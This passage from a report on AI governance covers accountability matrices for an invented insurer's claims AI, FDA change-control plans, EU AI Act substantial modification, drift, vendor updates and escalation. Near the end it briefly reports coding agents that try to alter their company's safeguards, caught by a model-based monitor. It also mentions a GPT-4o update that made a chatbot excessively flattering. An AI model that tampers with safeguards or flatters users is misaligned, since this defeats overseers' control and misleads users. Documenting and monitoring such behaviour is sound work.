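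A company could keep both signatures and still have one Accountable person per row by splitting the decision into two rows. The Intent Architect would answer for "approve the business purpose" and the Policy Auditor for "confirm that the controls passed their tests". An investigator could then tell who was accountable for the part that went wrong.

The Policy Auditor also signs policies and later audits how they work, so she is in effect checking decisions she helped to make. Goujon places the role in the second line, forbids its holder from writing policies in the area she audits, and asks internal audit to examine the approvals she signed. If internal audit skips that check, nobody independent reviews her approvals.

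Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta and Goujon include some later changes in their matrices but omit others:

| Later change | HADA | AAM/5C |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Yes, in rows on improving the model and approving its deployment | No |
| Vendor's update to the model | No | No |
| New permission | No | Yes, through new policies and reviews of new tools |
| Changed target or limit | Partly, through the model's targets | Yes |
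| Emergency stop | No | Yes |
| Return to service | No | No |

HADA's missing rows are surprising given its purpose. Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta list the lack of reliable kill switches among the problems they want to address, and designed the system so that a bank can easily replace one vendor's language model with another's. Goujon wants the software to check which version of a vendor's model is running at the start of each session, but doesn't assign anyone to decide what happens if the version has changed.

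### A worked example

The following matrix is invented. Suppose the insurer from the earlier sections uses AI to sort each new claim into one of three queues: quick payment, ordinary handling or fraud investigation. A vendor's language model reads the documents, and the insurer's own model gives each claim a fraud score. Claims above a certain score go to investigators. The system runs day and night. A project team produces this first draft:

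| Decision | Responsible | Accountable | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a retrained fraud model into use | Data scientists | Head of claims | AI risk specialist | Claims handlers |
| Respond to a vendor's update | IT operations | | Data scientists | Head of claims |
| Give the system a new permission | IT operations | Head of claims, head of IT | Privacy lawyer | AI risk specialist |
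| Change the score that sends a claim to investigators | Data scientists | Head of claims | | AI risk specialist |
| Stop the system in an emergency | IT operations | Head of claims | Data scientists, AI risk specialist | Claims handlers |
| Return the system to service | Data scientists | Lead data scientist | | Head of claims |

The quickest test is to count the names in the Accountable column for each decision. Nobody is accountable for the response to a vendor's update, so the new version will stay in use unless someone objects. Two people are accountable for a new permission, with no rule for resolving disagreements. The head of claims should probably be the one Accountable, because she answers for the payments the system might make, and the head of IT can be Consulted.

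A harder test is whether each accountable person has the power and information the decision requires. Smith and Erwin state the rule that authority must accompany accountability. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this to groups, arguing that a governance council needs the power to decide, not just recommend. At the insurer, the head of claims answers for an emergency stop, but only IT operations can switch the system off. She also answers for the fraud threshold, but nobody asks the head of investigations whether his staff could handle the extra cases from a lower threshold. If referrals doubled, honest customers might wait months for their money. The vendor sends its release notes to a purchasing manager who isn't in the matrix.

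Reading down the columns exposes other problems. According to the University of Connecticut guide *The Benefits of RACI Charting* (2017), a team that finds many Accountable entries under one role should ask whether duties are properly separated. The head of claims has four such entries. If her bonus depends on how fast the department settles claims, she has a reason to approve changes that speed up payment. The lead data scientist has only one, but it lets him approve his own team's repairs.

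The head of claims doesn't have to follow the AI risk specialist's advice, so consulting the specialist more often wouldn't solve this. RACI has no letter for a veto held by someone other than the Accountable person. The insurer can give the specialist a veto by adding a row, "confirm that the tests meet the agreed limits", making the specialist Accountable for it, and requiring that confirmation before a change goes live.

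The last test on paper is whether someone is available at all hours. If the head of claims works 40 of the 168 hours in a week and nobody stands in for her, she covers about 24% of the week. A fault that begins just after she leaves at 5 p.m. on Friday could continue for 64 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday. If the system sorts 50 claims an hour, it would process 3,200 in that time. The share of claims she covers would be higher than 24% if most arrive on weekdays.

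Keeping one person on duty at all hours would take at least five people working 40-hour weeks (168 / 40 = 4.2), and more to allow for holidays and illness. The insurer needs this coverage only for urgent decisions, since retraining can usually wait until Monday. An on-call rota would cost less than full shifts, but the person on call would need to be able to switch the system off from home. Goujon asks for a named deputy for every human role, which would help with holidays but not with nights unless someone is on duty.

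With these corrections, the matrix might look like this:

| Decision | Responsible | Accountable | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the tests meet the agreed limits | Risk analysts | AI risk specialist | Data scientists | Head of claims |
| Put a retrained fraud model into use | Data scientists | Head of claims | AI risk specialist | Claims handlers |
| Keep, restrict or suspend the system after a vendor's update | Data scientists, purchasing manager | Head of claims | AI risk specialist | Claims handlers |
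| Give the system a new permission | IT operations | Head of claims | Head of IT, privacy lawyer, AI risk specialist | Claims handlers |
| Change the score that sends a claim to investigators | Data scientists | Head of claims | Head of investigations, AI risk specialist | Claims handlers |
| Stop the system in an emergency | Engineer on call | Claims manager on call | | Head of claims, AI risk specialist, data scientists |
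| Return the system to service | Data scientists | Head of claims | AI risk specialist | Claims handlers, engineer on call |

The role of on-call claims manager rotates, but only one person holds it at a time, so exactly one person is always Accountable for the stop decision. That manager doesn't have to consult anyone. Restarting is deliberately slower because it requires the specialist's confirmation and then the head of claims' approval. The head of claims has even more Accountable entries than before, but she can no longer release a change by herself. A vendor's update may be running before anyone can test it, so the insurer also needs a fallback, such as having staff sort claims by hand until the specialist has seen the results.

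A complete matrix would need more rows, for instance on complaints and on notifying regulators. Even then, it would miss permissions that widen without anyone making a decision, because nobody would have an occasion to consult it.

A matrix can pass all these tests and still not describe what people do. Smith and Erwin distinguish between what someone thinks their job is, what others expect of them, and how they behave. The insurer could separately ask a claims handler, an engineer and the head of claims who can stop the system at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. If their answers differ, the insurer has a problem that nobody could have found by reading the matrix. A rehearsal would also show whether the person they name answers the phone.

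### Evidence that the labels matter

*Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Song and colleagues, July 2026) reports an experiment that moved the "accountable" label within a team of language models while keeping the models and their roles the same. The label belonged to the Chair, to the Critic, which ran on a different model, or to nobody.

The effect depended on the procedure that turned the models' contributions into a final answer. When the models voted or debated, the software never used the label. Average accuracy on mathematics problems was 57–60% with voting and 73–77% with debate, wherever the label was. In a procedure called Blender, the accountable model writes the final answer from the others' drafts. On questions that require combining facts from several texts, moving the label from the Chair to the Critic raised the average score from 0.34 to 0.42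 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the Critic's version did better in all three repeats. Chen and colleagues also ran a control procedure in which the Chair always wrote the final answer. Scores varied by a similar amount, but no placement of the label was consistently better.

The label therefore mattered only when it changed which model wrote the answer. Chen and colleagues also wondered whether the label should go to the model that performed better alone, but found no stable support for this. Each condition had only ten questions, so the size of the effect is uncertain too.

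The experiment is at most suggestive about human organisations. In the software, the label is an instruction about where to send the work. A person who becomes accountable may read a test report more carefully because she expects to have to explain her decision. She may also become too cautious, a danger that Cranefield and Oren mention in their review. The experiment had no equivalent of either reaction, and its tasks didn't include approvals by people, so the lack of an effect under voting doesn't show that accountability makes no difference in a company. A manager can still borrow the idea of following a change from proposal to release and checking that it reaches the accountable person, since naming her in the matrix doesn't let her stop a change that can go live without reaching her.

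There is little direct evidence that responsibility matrices improve the results of human teams. In *Creating effective academic research teams*, Brower, Nicklas and colleagues (2020) taught the method to medical researchers and collected comments from two teams that used it. Project managers reported that it helped them balance workloads, find tasks that needed more effort, and explain roles to new members. Brower and colleagues had no comparison group and were still planning to measure performance. They describe the matrix as a fluid document that teams keep changing, so even this modest support doesn't extend to a matrix that a team completes once and never updates.

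Health-care research offers more evidence about clear roles in general, which a team can achieve without a matrix. *Operationalizing interprofessional collaborative practice*, a review of studies of health-care teams, links unclear roles to duplicated work and missed tasks. In *Model of multidisciplinary teamwork in hip fracture care*, an interview study, staff gained clarity from protocols, formal care pathways and training. The most senior staff were more reluctant to follow the protocols, partly because they wanted more professional autonomy. An insurer could have the same problem if its head of claims thinks the matrix is only for junior employees.

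*What GPs do to meet accreditation standards*, a survey of roughly 900 general practices, is the closest test of whether naming an individual helps. Practices that assigned a key person to work on the standards were more likely to report improvement in emergency preparedness, but not clearly more likely to report improvement in prescription renewals. The practices judged their own improvement, and those that named someone may already have been better organised, so the survey can't show that naming a person caused the difference.

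## Deciding which changes need fresh approval

The insurer's matrix names the person who approves a retrained fraud model, but it doesn't specify which changes need her approval. Reviewing every edit to the assistant's instructions would overwhelm her, but if her staff decide for themselves which changes are too small to send her, they may let a harmful one through.

An organisation can avoid some repeat approvals by approving certain future changes along with the system itself. It writes a pre-approved change range, which sets out the changes staff may make without new approval and the tests each one must pass. The most developed example comes from US medical device regulation. The European Union's AI Act has a looser version.

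### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell medical devices, including software that reads scans or predicts illness. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, so later changes generally need another submission. A company that retrained its model every few months would be applying almost constantly. In 2019 the FDA therefore proposed the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, the FDA reviews both, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without new submissions.

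The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), replaced a December 2024 version in August 2025. It applies to all three main routes to the American market, including those for devices that resemble one already on sale and for the riskiest new devices. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that it also covers labelling, quality systems and the changes that still need a new submission.

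A plan has three parts. The right-hand column shows how a manufacturer might fill them in for a hypothetical device that looks for fractures on X-rays.

| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer writes | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change | Retrain the model every quarter on new images from the same types of X-ray machine |
| Modification protocol | How staff will develop, test and release the change | Test on 2,000 images that the developers have never seen; release only if the model finds at least 94% of fractures |
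| Impact assessment | Benefits, risks and ways to reduce the risks | Better results on recent images, but possible losses for children, so report their results separately |

The description of planned changes has to be narrow. In a 2024 draft covering all medical devices, the FDA wanted manufacturers to list each change separately and give a reason for it, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024). King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices* quotes the agency's preference for "only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated". "Improve the model" would not qualify because nobody could say in advance how to check it.

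The protocol contains the methods, the steps and the pass marks. If the plan includes several changes, the FDA recommends a traceability table linking each change to the relevant parts of the protocol. Without one, a manufacturer could test a new type of X-ray machine with the procedure it wrote for routine retraining. The agency also wants manufacturers to keep the test data away from the people who train the model. If a change misses its pass mark, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the change, as *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) notes. The record is useful even though the change never reached patients, because three failures in a row suggest a problem with the data or the method.

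*Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) sorts the permissible changes into three kinds. A manufacturer may alter the inputs, for instance by making the software work with new equipment. It may retrain the model or adapt its architecture. It may also slightly adjust the intended use, but larger changes of use still need FDA review.

The manufacturer of Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a form of lung scarring, for example, retrained its model under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the original device's targets for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it identifies) and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training and the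 test sets. The manufacturer also compared the new version's results for subgroups of patients with the previous version's, to confirm that the update hadn't made the results meaningfully worse.

Few manufacturers use these plans. By June 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, according to a Congressional Research Service figure cited by the consultancy IntuitionLabs. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports research by Patryk Dabek and colleagues in which most manufacturers of AI devices had no plan. IntuitionLabs also cites another consultancy's estimate that 10.2% of new AI clearances included a plan by 2025. Timing must be part of the reason, since the first final guidance for AI devices came out only in December 2024. But a plan also takes effort to write and covers only what the manufacturer can foresee, so it is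 of little use to a company that doesn't know what its next model will look like.

These numbers measure how many manufacturers wrote a plan, but they don't show whether devices with plans fail less often, which is what an organisation copying the method would most want to know.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider (usually the developer) must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, documentation and human oversight. A "substantial modification" after release requires a new assessment.

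CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a European think tank, divides the definition of a substantial change into two conditions. A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose that the provider assessed. Size alone doesn't decide whether a change is substantial, so a big improvement in accuracy that the provider planned for can be exempt, and a modest new feature it never considered can count.

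Under an explicit exemption in Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release, or to its performance, are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, at the initial assessment, and put them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 describes these systems as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which fits a model that adjusts itself every night better than one that engineers retrain by hand. A provider that retrains by hand can probably still rely on the general definition of substantial modification, which also excludes planned changes.

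The Act is much vaguer than the FDA's guidance about what a plan must contain. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* observes that the Act does not specify how detailed the predetermined range of changes must be. CERRE sees a strategic choice for providers, because defining the initial assessment broadly means fewer reassessments later. In an extreme case, a provider could write "periodic retraining to maintain performance" and treat almost any new version as planned. CERRE adds that the changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, so a broad description wouldn't excuse a new kind of risk.

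According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of most systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses carry out their own conformity assessments, without an outside body. For hiring software, then, a new assessment normally means that the provider checks its own product again. AI in products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices, faces more independent review.

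None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety law. The regulation did not change the definition of substantial modification or the exemption for learning systems.

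Systems already on the market by those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This gives companies with older systems a reason to describe their updates as insignificant. An auditor examining such a company in 2028 should look at the updates themselves as well as how the company describes them.

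CERRE uses a retailer's hiring software to show how hard the labels are to apply. If the retailer starts using it to judge employees for promotion, feeds in attendance records and adds analysis of video interviews, it has probably made a substantial modification. Smaller changes are less clear:

- The retailer uses the software for all its vacancies instead of just entry-level ones.
- It retrains the model on the past twelve months of applications, and accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups.
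- It lowers the score needed for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer one.

The European Commission is preparing guidelines on such cases but had not published them when CERRE wrote in June 2026. *Update Opacity* (2026) gives a clearer example, in which a system acquires a new intended purpose when it moves from "decision support" to "automated decision". An organisation can make that change without touching the model, by removing the person who confirmed each result.

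The retailer also needs to know whether it has become a provider. Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes over the provider's duties. The original provider must then supply documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing. It has no such duty if it clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A deployer should therefore check its contract before reconfiguring a general-purpose assistant to rank job applicants.

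### Choosing a method

Few organisations outside medicine have a regulator that reviews their plans, and SR 26-2, the American guidance on banks' models, leaves each bank to set its own policy on changes. An organisation can choose among three methods.

| Method | What happens to a retrained fraud model | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every change | It waits for the head of claims | Nothing goes live without a decision | Slow, and the approver may stop reading |
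| Approve by size of effect | Staff test it and send it to her only if results move by more than a set amount | Her attention goes to changes with visible effects | Depends on measuring the right effects |
| Approve a range | It goes live if retraining is on the list and it passes the agreed tests | Fast, with limits that everyone knows in advance | Covers only what people foresaw |

Requiring approval for every change can leave people using a worse system. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* notes that the cost and paperwork of reassessment in Europe often lead manufacturers to sell devices with a model that never changes. Drift gradually makes such a model less accurate. The reform would add predetermined plans to EU device law partly for this reason. The insurer has the same problem if a correction for a new type of fraud waits three weeks for approval.

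If a change needs fresh approval only when its effect is large, someone must first test it to learn how large the effect is. Whoever chooses the test therefore has considerable influence over whether the approver hears of the change. If a data scientist measures only accuracy, a change that doubles customers' waiting time will look small.

Approving a range means approving a procedure whose results don't exist yet. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* argues that when a system is retrained, the accuracy that the EU will require providers to declare should describe the training recipe, because the accuracy of one saved version does not describe the next. It also notes that neither the AI Act nor the FDA's plans explicitly call for a failure rate, meaning how often the recipe produces a bad version. Before approving monthly retraining, the insurer could estimate this rate by having its data scientists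 repeat the procedure on each of the past twelve months' data and count how many of the twelve models would have failed. If four would have, the recipe isn't ready for a range, even if the latest model is excellent.

Most organisations should probably combine the methods. For the insurer, retraining on the same kind of data could fall within a range, and so could corrections to the wording of letters. Some changes should need fresh approval whatever the test results:

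- a new purpose, or a new group of people affected
- a new tool or permission, such as the power to make payments
- the removal of a filter, a human check or another safeguard
- any change that nobody has tested before

Any change on neither list should need approval by default. Otherwise staff can assume that unlisted changes are permitted, even though nobody has written tests for changes they didn't anticipate.

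### How small losses add up

A limit on each change doesn't necessarily limit the total effect of several changes. Suppose a model is 92% accurate when the organisation approves it and loses one percentage point at each monthly update. After a year, it is 80% accurate. This example assumes that staff can measure accuracy exactly. With a sample of test cases, a one-point loss can be hard to tell from chance.

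Staff could compare each version with the previous one and release it if its score has fallen by no more than one percentage point. Or they could compare each version with the approved baseline of 92% and release it if it scores at least 90%, two points below that baseline.

| Monthly update | Accuracy of the new version | Compared with the last version | Compared with the approved baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
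| 1 | 91% | Release | Release |
| 2 | 90% | Release | Release |
| 3 | 89% | Release | Stop |
| 6 | 86% | Release | Not reached |
| 12 | 80% | Release | Not reached |

Under the version-to-version rule, staff release all twelve updates, each correctly approved, and the model ends the year at 80% accuracy. If it handles 10,000 claims a month, its monthly errors rise from 800 to 2,000. Under the baseline rule, staff don't release the third update. The version at 90% remains in use, and someone has to find out why retraining keeps making the model worse.

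The baseline rule allows a drop of two points instead of one, but it is stricter because those two points cover all the updates together. The insurer can use both rules, since comparing each update with the last version catches a sudden drop that still leaves the model above the floor. This could happen if earlier updates had raised its accuracy to 95%.

The baseline only helps if it stays fixed. If someone records 90% as the new baseline after the second update because that version is now in use, the floor falls to 88% and the next two updates pass. If staff do this after every second update, all twelve pass again and the model still ends at 80%. Changing the baseline is therefore a separate decision, and the data scientists whose updates it would let through shouldn't make it alone.

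If the data scientists replace last year's test claims with newer and easier ones, a model that has got worse can still score 92%. They need to keep a working copy of the approved version and run both versions on the same claims. A vendor may withdraw the old version of its model, so the insurer should at least keep that version's answers to a fixed set of claims.

The Fibresolve update used both kinds of comparison. The targets for overall sensitivity and specificity were those of the original device, so repeated updates under the same terms couldn't lower them. Subgroup results were compared with those of the previous version. This makes no difference at the first update, when the previous version is the original. But over ten updates, performance in a small subgroup could fall a little each time while the overall results stayed above their targets.

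EU law may have a similar gap. In a draft held by Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, the European Parliament defined a substantial modification as "a modification or a series of modifications", but the final definition refers only to "a change". A regulator might still treat many small updates as one change, but the wording no longer makes this clear. CERRE suggests that the EU's AI Office consider checking periodically whether many small updates have added up to a substantial modification, while noting the extra burden on companies. The suggestion carries some weight because CERRE generally favours leniency towards routine updates, and its series had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft. For an organisation that already tests every version, also comparing each one with the baseline takes little extra work.

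### Harm that nobody measures

Neither rule helps if an update does damage that the tests don't measure. Suppose 500 of the insurer's 10,000 monthly claims come from customers writing in their second language, and the insurer doesn't record this. An update cuts the model's accuracy on those claims from 92% to 60% but raises it on the other 9,500 from 92% to about 93.7%, so overall accuracy stays at about 92%.

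| Claims | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|
| Second-language customers (500) | 40 | 200 |
| Everyone else (9,500) | 760 | 600 |
| All claims (10,000) | 800 | 800 |

Overall accuracy is still exactly 92%. The update passes the version-to-version rule and the baseline rule, and it would pass even if the insurer allowed no loss, so tightening the limit can't solve the problem. A real example is OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the company's chatbot excessively flattering. It went out because the tests used to decide on its release didn't measure that fault.

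Measuring subgroups helps only with the groups that somebody thought to define. The insurer can catch some problems in other groups by comparing individual decisions as well as scores. In this example, at least 320 claims changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, although the score didn't move. Half of those claims came from a group that makes up 5% of customers. A claims handler who read 40 of them would expect to find about 20 letters from people writing in their second language, and would probably notice the pattern even if she hadn't suspected a problem. A rule could require this kind of review whenever more than 2% of decisions change, regardless of accuracy.

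An update to one system can also cause damage in another. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how sensitive its alarms should be after surgery. Acting within its change plan, the vendor of the risk system recalibrates it on more recent patients and makes it more accurate for elderly people. But a given risk score now refers to a different mix of patients, so the alarm system may get worse although nobody has changed it. Patients on the ward could become less safe even if every measurement of the updated product improves. The hospital, which connected the two systems, is best placed to test them together, and its own range should require that.

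Using another AI model to grade the test answers, as is common with written output, creates a further problem. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) finds that the FDA's guidance on change plans sets no validation thresholds for these AI judges. A 2026 FDA discussion paper on generative AI devices holds AI judges to the same standard of independence as human adjudicators, but does not settle what evidence is enough when a judge's scores determine which update goes ahead. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* proposes an independent clinical evaluation of such updates, but nobody has yet tested this in practice. An insurer that uses an AI judge to grade its assistant's draft letters should at least keep the judge's version fixed. If the judge and the assistant both change in the same month, a higher score might reflect better letters or more lenient grading.

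### Who sets the limits and who may alter them

Under the FDA's system, the manufacturer proposes the limits and the agency decides whether to accept them. King & Spalding explain that the plan containing these limits becomes part of the device's marketing authorisation. A manufacturer that wants wider limits must therefore generally go back to the FDA. For most uses on the EU's high-risk list, the provider both sets the limits and judges its own compliance.

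An ordinary company has to create this separation internally. The people who build the model know best which changes are likely and should propose the range, but they also benefit most from generous limits. The insurer could add three rows to its matrix:

| Decision | Responsible | Accountable | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the test limits and the approved baseline | Risk analysts | AI risk specialist | Data scientists, head of investigations | Head of claims |
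| Decide which kinds of change need no fresh approval | Data scientists | Head of claims | AI risk specialist, privacy lawyer | Claims handlers |
| Suspend the range or tighten its limits | Risk analysts | AI risk specialist | | Head of claims, data scientists |

With the range in place, the head of claims doesn't have to approve each retrained model. The specialist still has to confirm that the test results meet the agreed limits, so the data scientists can't release their own work unchecked.

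The limits on pre-approved changes should be easier to tighten than to loosen. If two updates in a row fail, the specialist can suspend the pre-approved range in an afternoon, and each change then needs approval from the head of claims again. Adding a new kind of change should require the same evidence and the same people as the original approval. The insurer should also record who asked for wider limits and why. A request made the day after a failed test deserves more suspicion than one made after a year of good results.

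A range also needs an expiry date, because drift can make its limits unsuitable even if nobody makes any changes under it. Expiry can depend on use as well as time, for example after twelve months or ten updates, whichever comes first.

### When a vendor updates without notice

A deployer controls only its own use of a vendor's model, but it can decide in advance how to respond to an update, including how much the system may do before anyone has tested the new version.

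The law gives a deployer limited help. CERRE finds that the AI Act largely does not address how companies should notify one another about changes. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to have a written agreement that covers the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Under the July 2026 amendments, breaches of this duty can lead to fines. The retailer's hiring-software vendor could use the article to ask for information from the company that supplies its language model. The retailer, as an ordinary deployer, depends much more on its contract.

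The most useful contract terms are advance notice of updates, the right to stay on a fixed version for a stated period, and a version number that the deployer's software can read. Staying on a fixed version only delays the change, because vendors eventually withdraw old models, so the deployer still has to test the replacement before then. Some vendors will refuse these terms to a small deployer, which should then limit what it uses the system for, since it may have to accept a replacement at any time.

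If the insurer finds that its vendor has already switched models, it could respond in this order:

1. Record the time of the discovery and ask the vendor when the switch happened.
2. Treat the new version as unapproved, and stop any payments or letters that would otherwise go out without a person's check.
3. Run the fixed set of test claims and compare the answers with the approved baseline.
4. Read a sample of the answers that changed.
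5. Keep, restrict or suspend the system by a set deadline, such as three working days.
6. Review decisions made between the switch and the discovery, starting with those that are hardest to reverse.

The deadline prevents a temporary restriction from becoming permanent through neglect, or from lapsing because people have got used to the new version. If the deadline passes without a decision, the restriction should stay in place.

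The last step, reviewing what the system did before anyone noticed the change, is easy to forget. If the vendor switched models on the 3rd and the insurer noticed on the 20th, a successful test on the 21st can justify using the system from then on. It may also offer some reassurance about the seventeen days before the insurer noticed, but only if the vendor can confirm that the same version was running throughout. If the test fails, someone has to find the customers whose claims the system wrongly sent to investigators during those days, because they are still waiting for their money.

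## Monitoring the system and escalating what is found

The insurer's response plan can't start until someone notices a change. To shorten that delay, someone has to watch the running system, and their findings have to reach a person with the authority to act on them. Passing findings to that person is called escalation.

### What each line should watch

For the insurer's claims-sorting system, the first and second lines could divide the watching as follows:

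| Signal | First line | Second line |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Compare this week's claims with those used to test the model | Set how large a shift calls for a review |
| Outputs | Track the share of claims sent to each queue | Sort a sample of claims again, independently |
| Outcomes | Record which suspicious claims proved fraudulent | Compare the model's scores with those results |
| Complaints | Tag complaints about decisions the system influenced | Read a sample, including complaints that staff dismissed |
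| Overrides | Record when and why handlers reject the system's answer | Check that handlers still read what they approve |
| Permissions | Compare what the system can do with the approved list, every day | Investigate any unexplained difference |

Internal auditors check what people did about past alerts and complaints, without repeating the monitoring itself. They need good records to do this. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) says that a bank's monitoring plan may include procedures for responding to problems, and that documentation helps a bank track recommendations, responses and exceptions.

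Outcomes are the best evidence of whether the system is right, but they arrive late and incomplete. An investigation can take months, and staff rarely look again at a claim they have paid, so the insurer may never learn how much fraud went through the quick-payment queue. It could find out by sending a small random share of those claims to investigators. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, November 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, lists missing or late outcomes among the common difficulties of monitoring.

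Inputs and outputs are available immediately, so organisations tend to rely on them, but they are only indirect evidence of how well the model is working. After a storm, claims for roof damage might triple without the model making more mistakes. Or fraudsters might learn to write claims that look like honest ones, and the inputs would barely change while the model got worse. Researchers call the second case concept drift, a change in the relationship between the inputs and the right answer. Only two of the 94 sources monitored concept drift.

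If handlers override 6% of the system's answers in January and 1% in June, the system may have improved or the handlers may have stopped reading them. A record of overrides is still valuable because each justified override is a near miss, a failure that someone caught before it did harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that other high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, while no widely adopted system does so for AI.

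Complaints come only from people who notice a problem and think it worth reporting. A customer the insurer overpaid has little reason to complain. Permissions are much easier to monitor, because any difference between the approved list and the actual settings is enough to start an inquiry.

### What researchers have tested in live use

Of the 94 sources in their review, Naveed and colleagues found 78 that present a monitoring method or tool. They sorted these by the evidence offered:

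| Evidence that the method or tool works | Sources |
|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 45 |
| Tests on stored data or in controlled settings | 24 |
| Tests in live use | 9 |

Most of the 45 are vendors' product pages. One vendor reports that over 4,000 teams use its product, and another that it has monitored more than 10 billion model outputs. These figures show that customers bought the products, but they don't measure whether the products catch failures. A third claims that incidents are resolved 20–30% faster, which is more useful to a buyer, but it offers no formal evaluation.

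Evidence is weakest for generative AI. Of the 50 sources that cover it, 33 are product websites. When researchers ran tests, they mostly measured technical performance, such as detection accuracy and speed. They seldom examined whether staff made better decisions or the business did better as a result.

The 45 aren't necessarily bad tools, since a vendor may have good test results that it hasn't published. But the review included only methods that practitioners had built or used, so organisations may already depend on many of the 45. A buyer can ask a vendor to run its tool on the buyer's own past failures and count how many it finds.

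### From first alert to action

Suppose one day the share of claims sent to fraud investigators rises from 5% to 8%. The signal has to pass through six steps, and it can stop at any of them.

| Step | What should happen | How the signal can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Software notifies the data scientist on duty | The threshold is too high, or the message goes to someone who has left |
| Triage | She rules out a false alarm and rates the severity | She has had forty false alarms this week and closes it unread |
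| Investigation | She and the fraud investigators look for the cause | Each team thinks the fault lies with another team or the vendor |
| Decision | The head of claims keeps, restricts or suspends the system | She waits for certainty, or for the next meeting |
| Action | IT operations makes the change and staff review affected claims | Nobody on duty has access, or staff forget the customers already affected |
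| Follow-up | The AI risk specialist confirms that the problem has gone | Everyone assumes that the repair worked |

Mistakes in triage are the hardest to notice afterwards, because a wrongly closed alert looks the same in the records as a correctly closed one. The AI risk specialist could reopen twenty random closed alerts a month and check whether she agrees with the decision to close them. The insurer can also set a time limit for each step. For example, if the data scientist doesn't acknowledge a severe alert within 30 minutes, the software should notify the next person on the list.

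The most frequently reported difficulty in the review by Naveed and colleagues was finding which component caused a failure, which 31 sources mentioned. Unclear responsibilities and missing skills came next, with 30. Failures are hard to trace partly because monitoring covers systems only in pieces, and none of the sources covered the whole system, from data preparation to effects on the business. The head of claims should therefore be able to restrict the system once she has enough evidence that something is wrong, even if she doesn't know the cause. The search for the cause can continue while staff sort claims by hand.

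Many organisations have no plan for what to do after monitoring detects a problem. In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops with outside experts and federal staff. One participant complained that it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected" (Rao, Keller and colleagues, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, 2026).

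Figures on complete escalation paths are rare. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, studied 156 severe incidents from April to June 2025 in a Microsoft service that runs AI models for customers. In 48% of them, staff only monitored the incident, typically because the fault was temporary or corrected itself, but this still took up staff time. A quarter of incidents took longer than about 32 hours to bring under control in April, and longer than 49 hours in May. Ranganathan and colleagues attribute these delays to slow manual repairs. Restarting a faulty component or moving traffic away from it was quicker than changing the code.

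Those incidents were service failures such as timeouts and crashes, which usually produce an error code. The insurer's system can send an honest customer to a fraud investigator while every technical reading is normal. Wrong decisions are therefore likely to take longer to find than the failures in Microsoft's records.

OpenAI has described how it monitors the AI agents its staff use to write code, some of which can inspect the company's safeguards and try to alter them. According to IT Brief UK, another AI model reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end, gives it a category and a severity level, and alerts people to suspicious cases. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents Revealing Misalignment Risks* gives the company's figures for roughly five months, during which the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions and sent about 1,000 to human reviewers with a moderate severity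 rating. None received the highest rating.

About 200 cases a month is few enough for people to read properly, but the count doesn't include misbehaviour the monitor missed. OpenAI found that the monitor did better than reports from employees, which is encouraging, though both could have overlooked the same problems. The review also happens after the session, when the agent may already have done damage. OpenAI eventually plans to check actions before the agent takes them.

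### How long detection and decisions take

Two calculations show how slow an ordinary arrangement can be. Both are illustrations with invented numbers.
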